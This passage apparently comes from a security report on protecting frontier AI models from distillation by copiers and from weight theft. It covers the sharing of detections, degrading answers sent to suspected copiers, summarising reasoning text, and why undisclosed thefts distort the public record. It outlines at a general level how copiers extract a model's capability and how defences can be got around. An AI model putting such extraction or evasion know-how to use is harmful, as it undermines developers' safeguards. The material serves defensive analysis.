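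Analysts at one company see only part of a campaign to copy a model, so the agencies want developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they find. The agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training.

Automatic defences can do more of this work than staff can. Anthropic has a smaller model shorten some of the text its main model writes between steps, which removes reasoning that a copier could learn from. When Anthropic trained models on the altered text, they gained less in coding and cyber skills, though the results for biology were mixed. As of the August report, Anthropic did this shortening only for Fable 5 and described its distillation defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

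No security team can completely stop distillation while the developer sells the model's answers to the public. Blocking distillation also makes the weights a more attractive target, so a short-staffed developer should secure the weights before putting much effort into stopping distillation.

### Thefts that nobody has found

The public record leaves out thefts that nobody has detected or disclosed, which makes defences look better than they are, but it also leaves out most of the attacks that security teams have stopped, which has the opposite effect.

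None of these cases involved stolen weights, but that is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Suppose a theft by a competent state has a 20 per cent chance of becoming public within a few years. If states had stolen weights three times, there would still be a 51 per cent chance that none of the thefts had become public.

A thief who used a zero-day could stay hidden for a long time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND study which found that zero-days remained secret for an average of 6.9 years after being found by people who planned to exploit them. Disclosure can be slow even after a company discovers a breach. OpenAI told its employees about the messaging breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it from *The New York Times* more than a year later.

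Companies also differ in how much they reveal. Anthropic appears in several of these cases partly because it publishes long reports about its own failures. A company that publishes less could look safer despite having a worse record.

Hindsight makes it easy to overestimate what extra staff would have achieved. Once a breach is public, anyone can see which supplier or employee needed watching. A manager who hired five more people a year earlier would have had to guess which ones to watch, and might have assigned all five people to something else.

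A short-staffed team may not have time to study every unusual upload, but if it keeps detailed logs for several years, it can go back to them when a tip arrives, as Google did with Ding.
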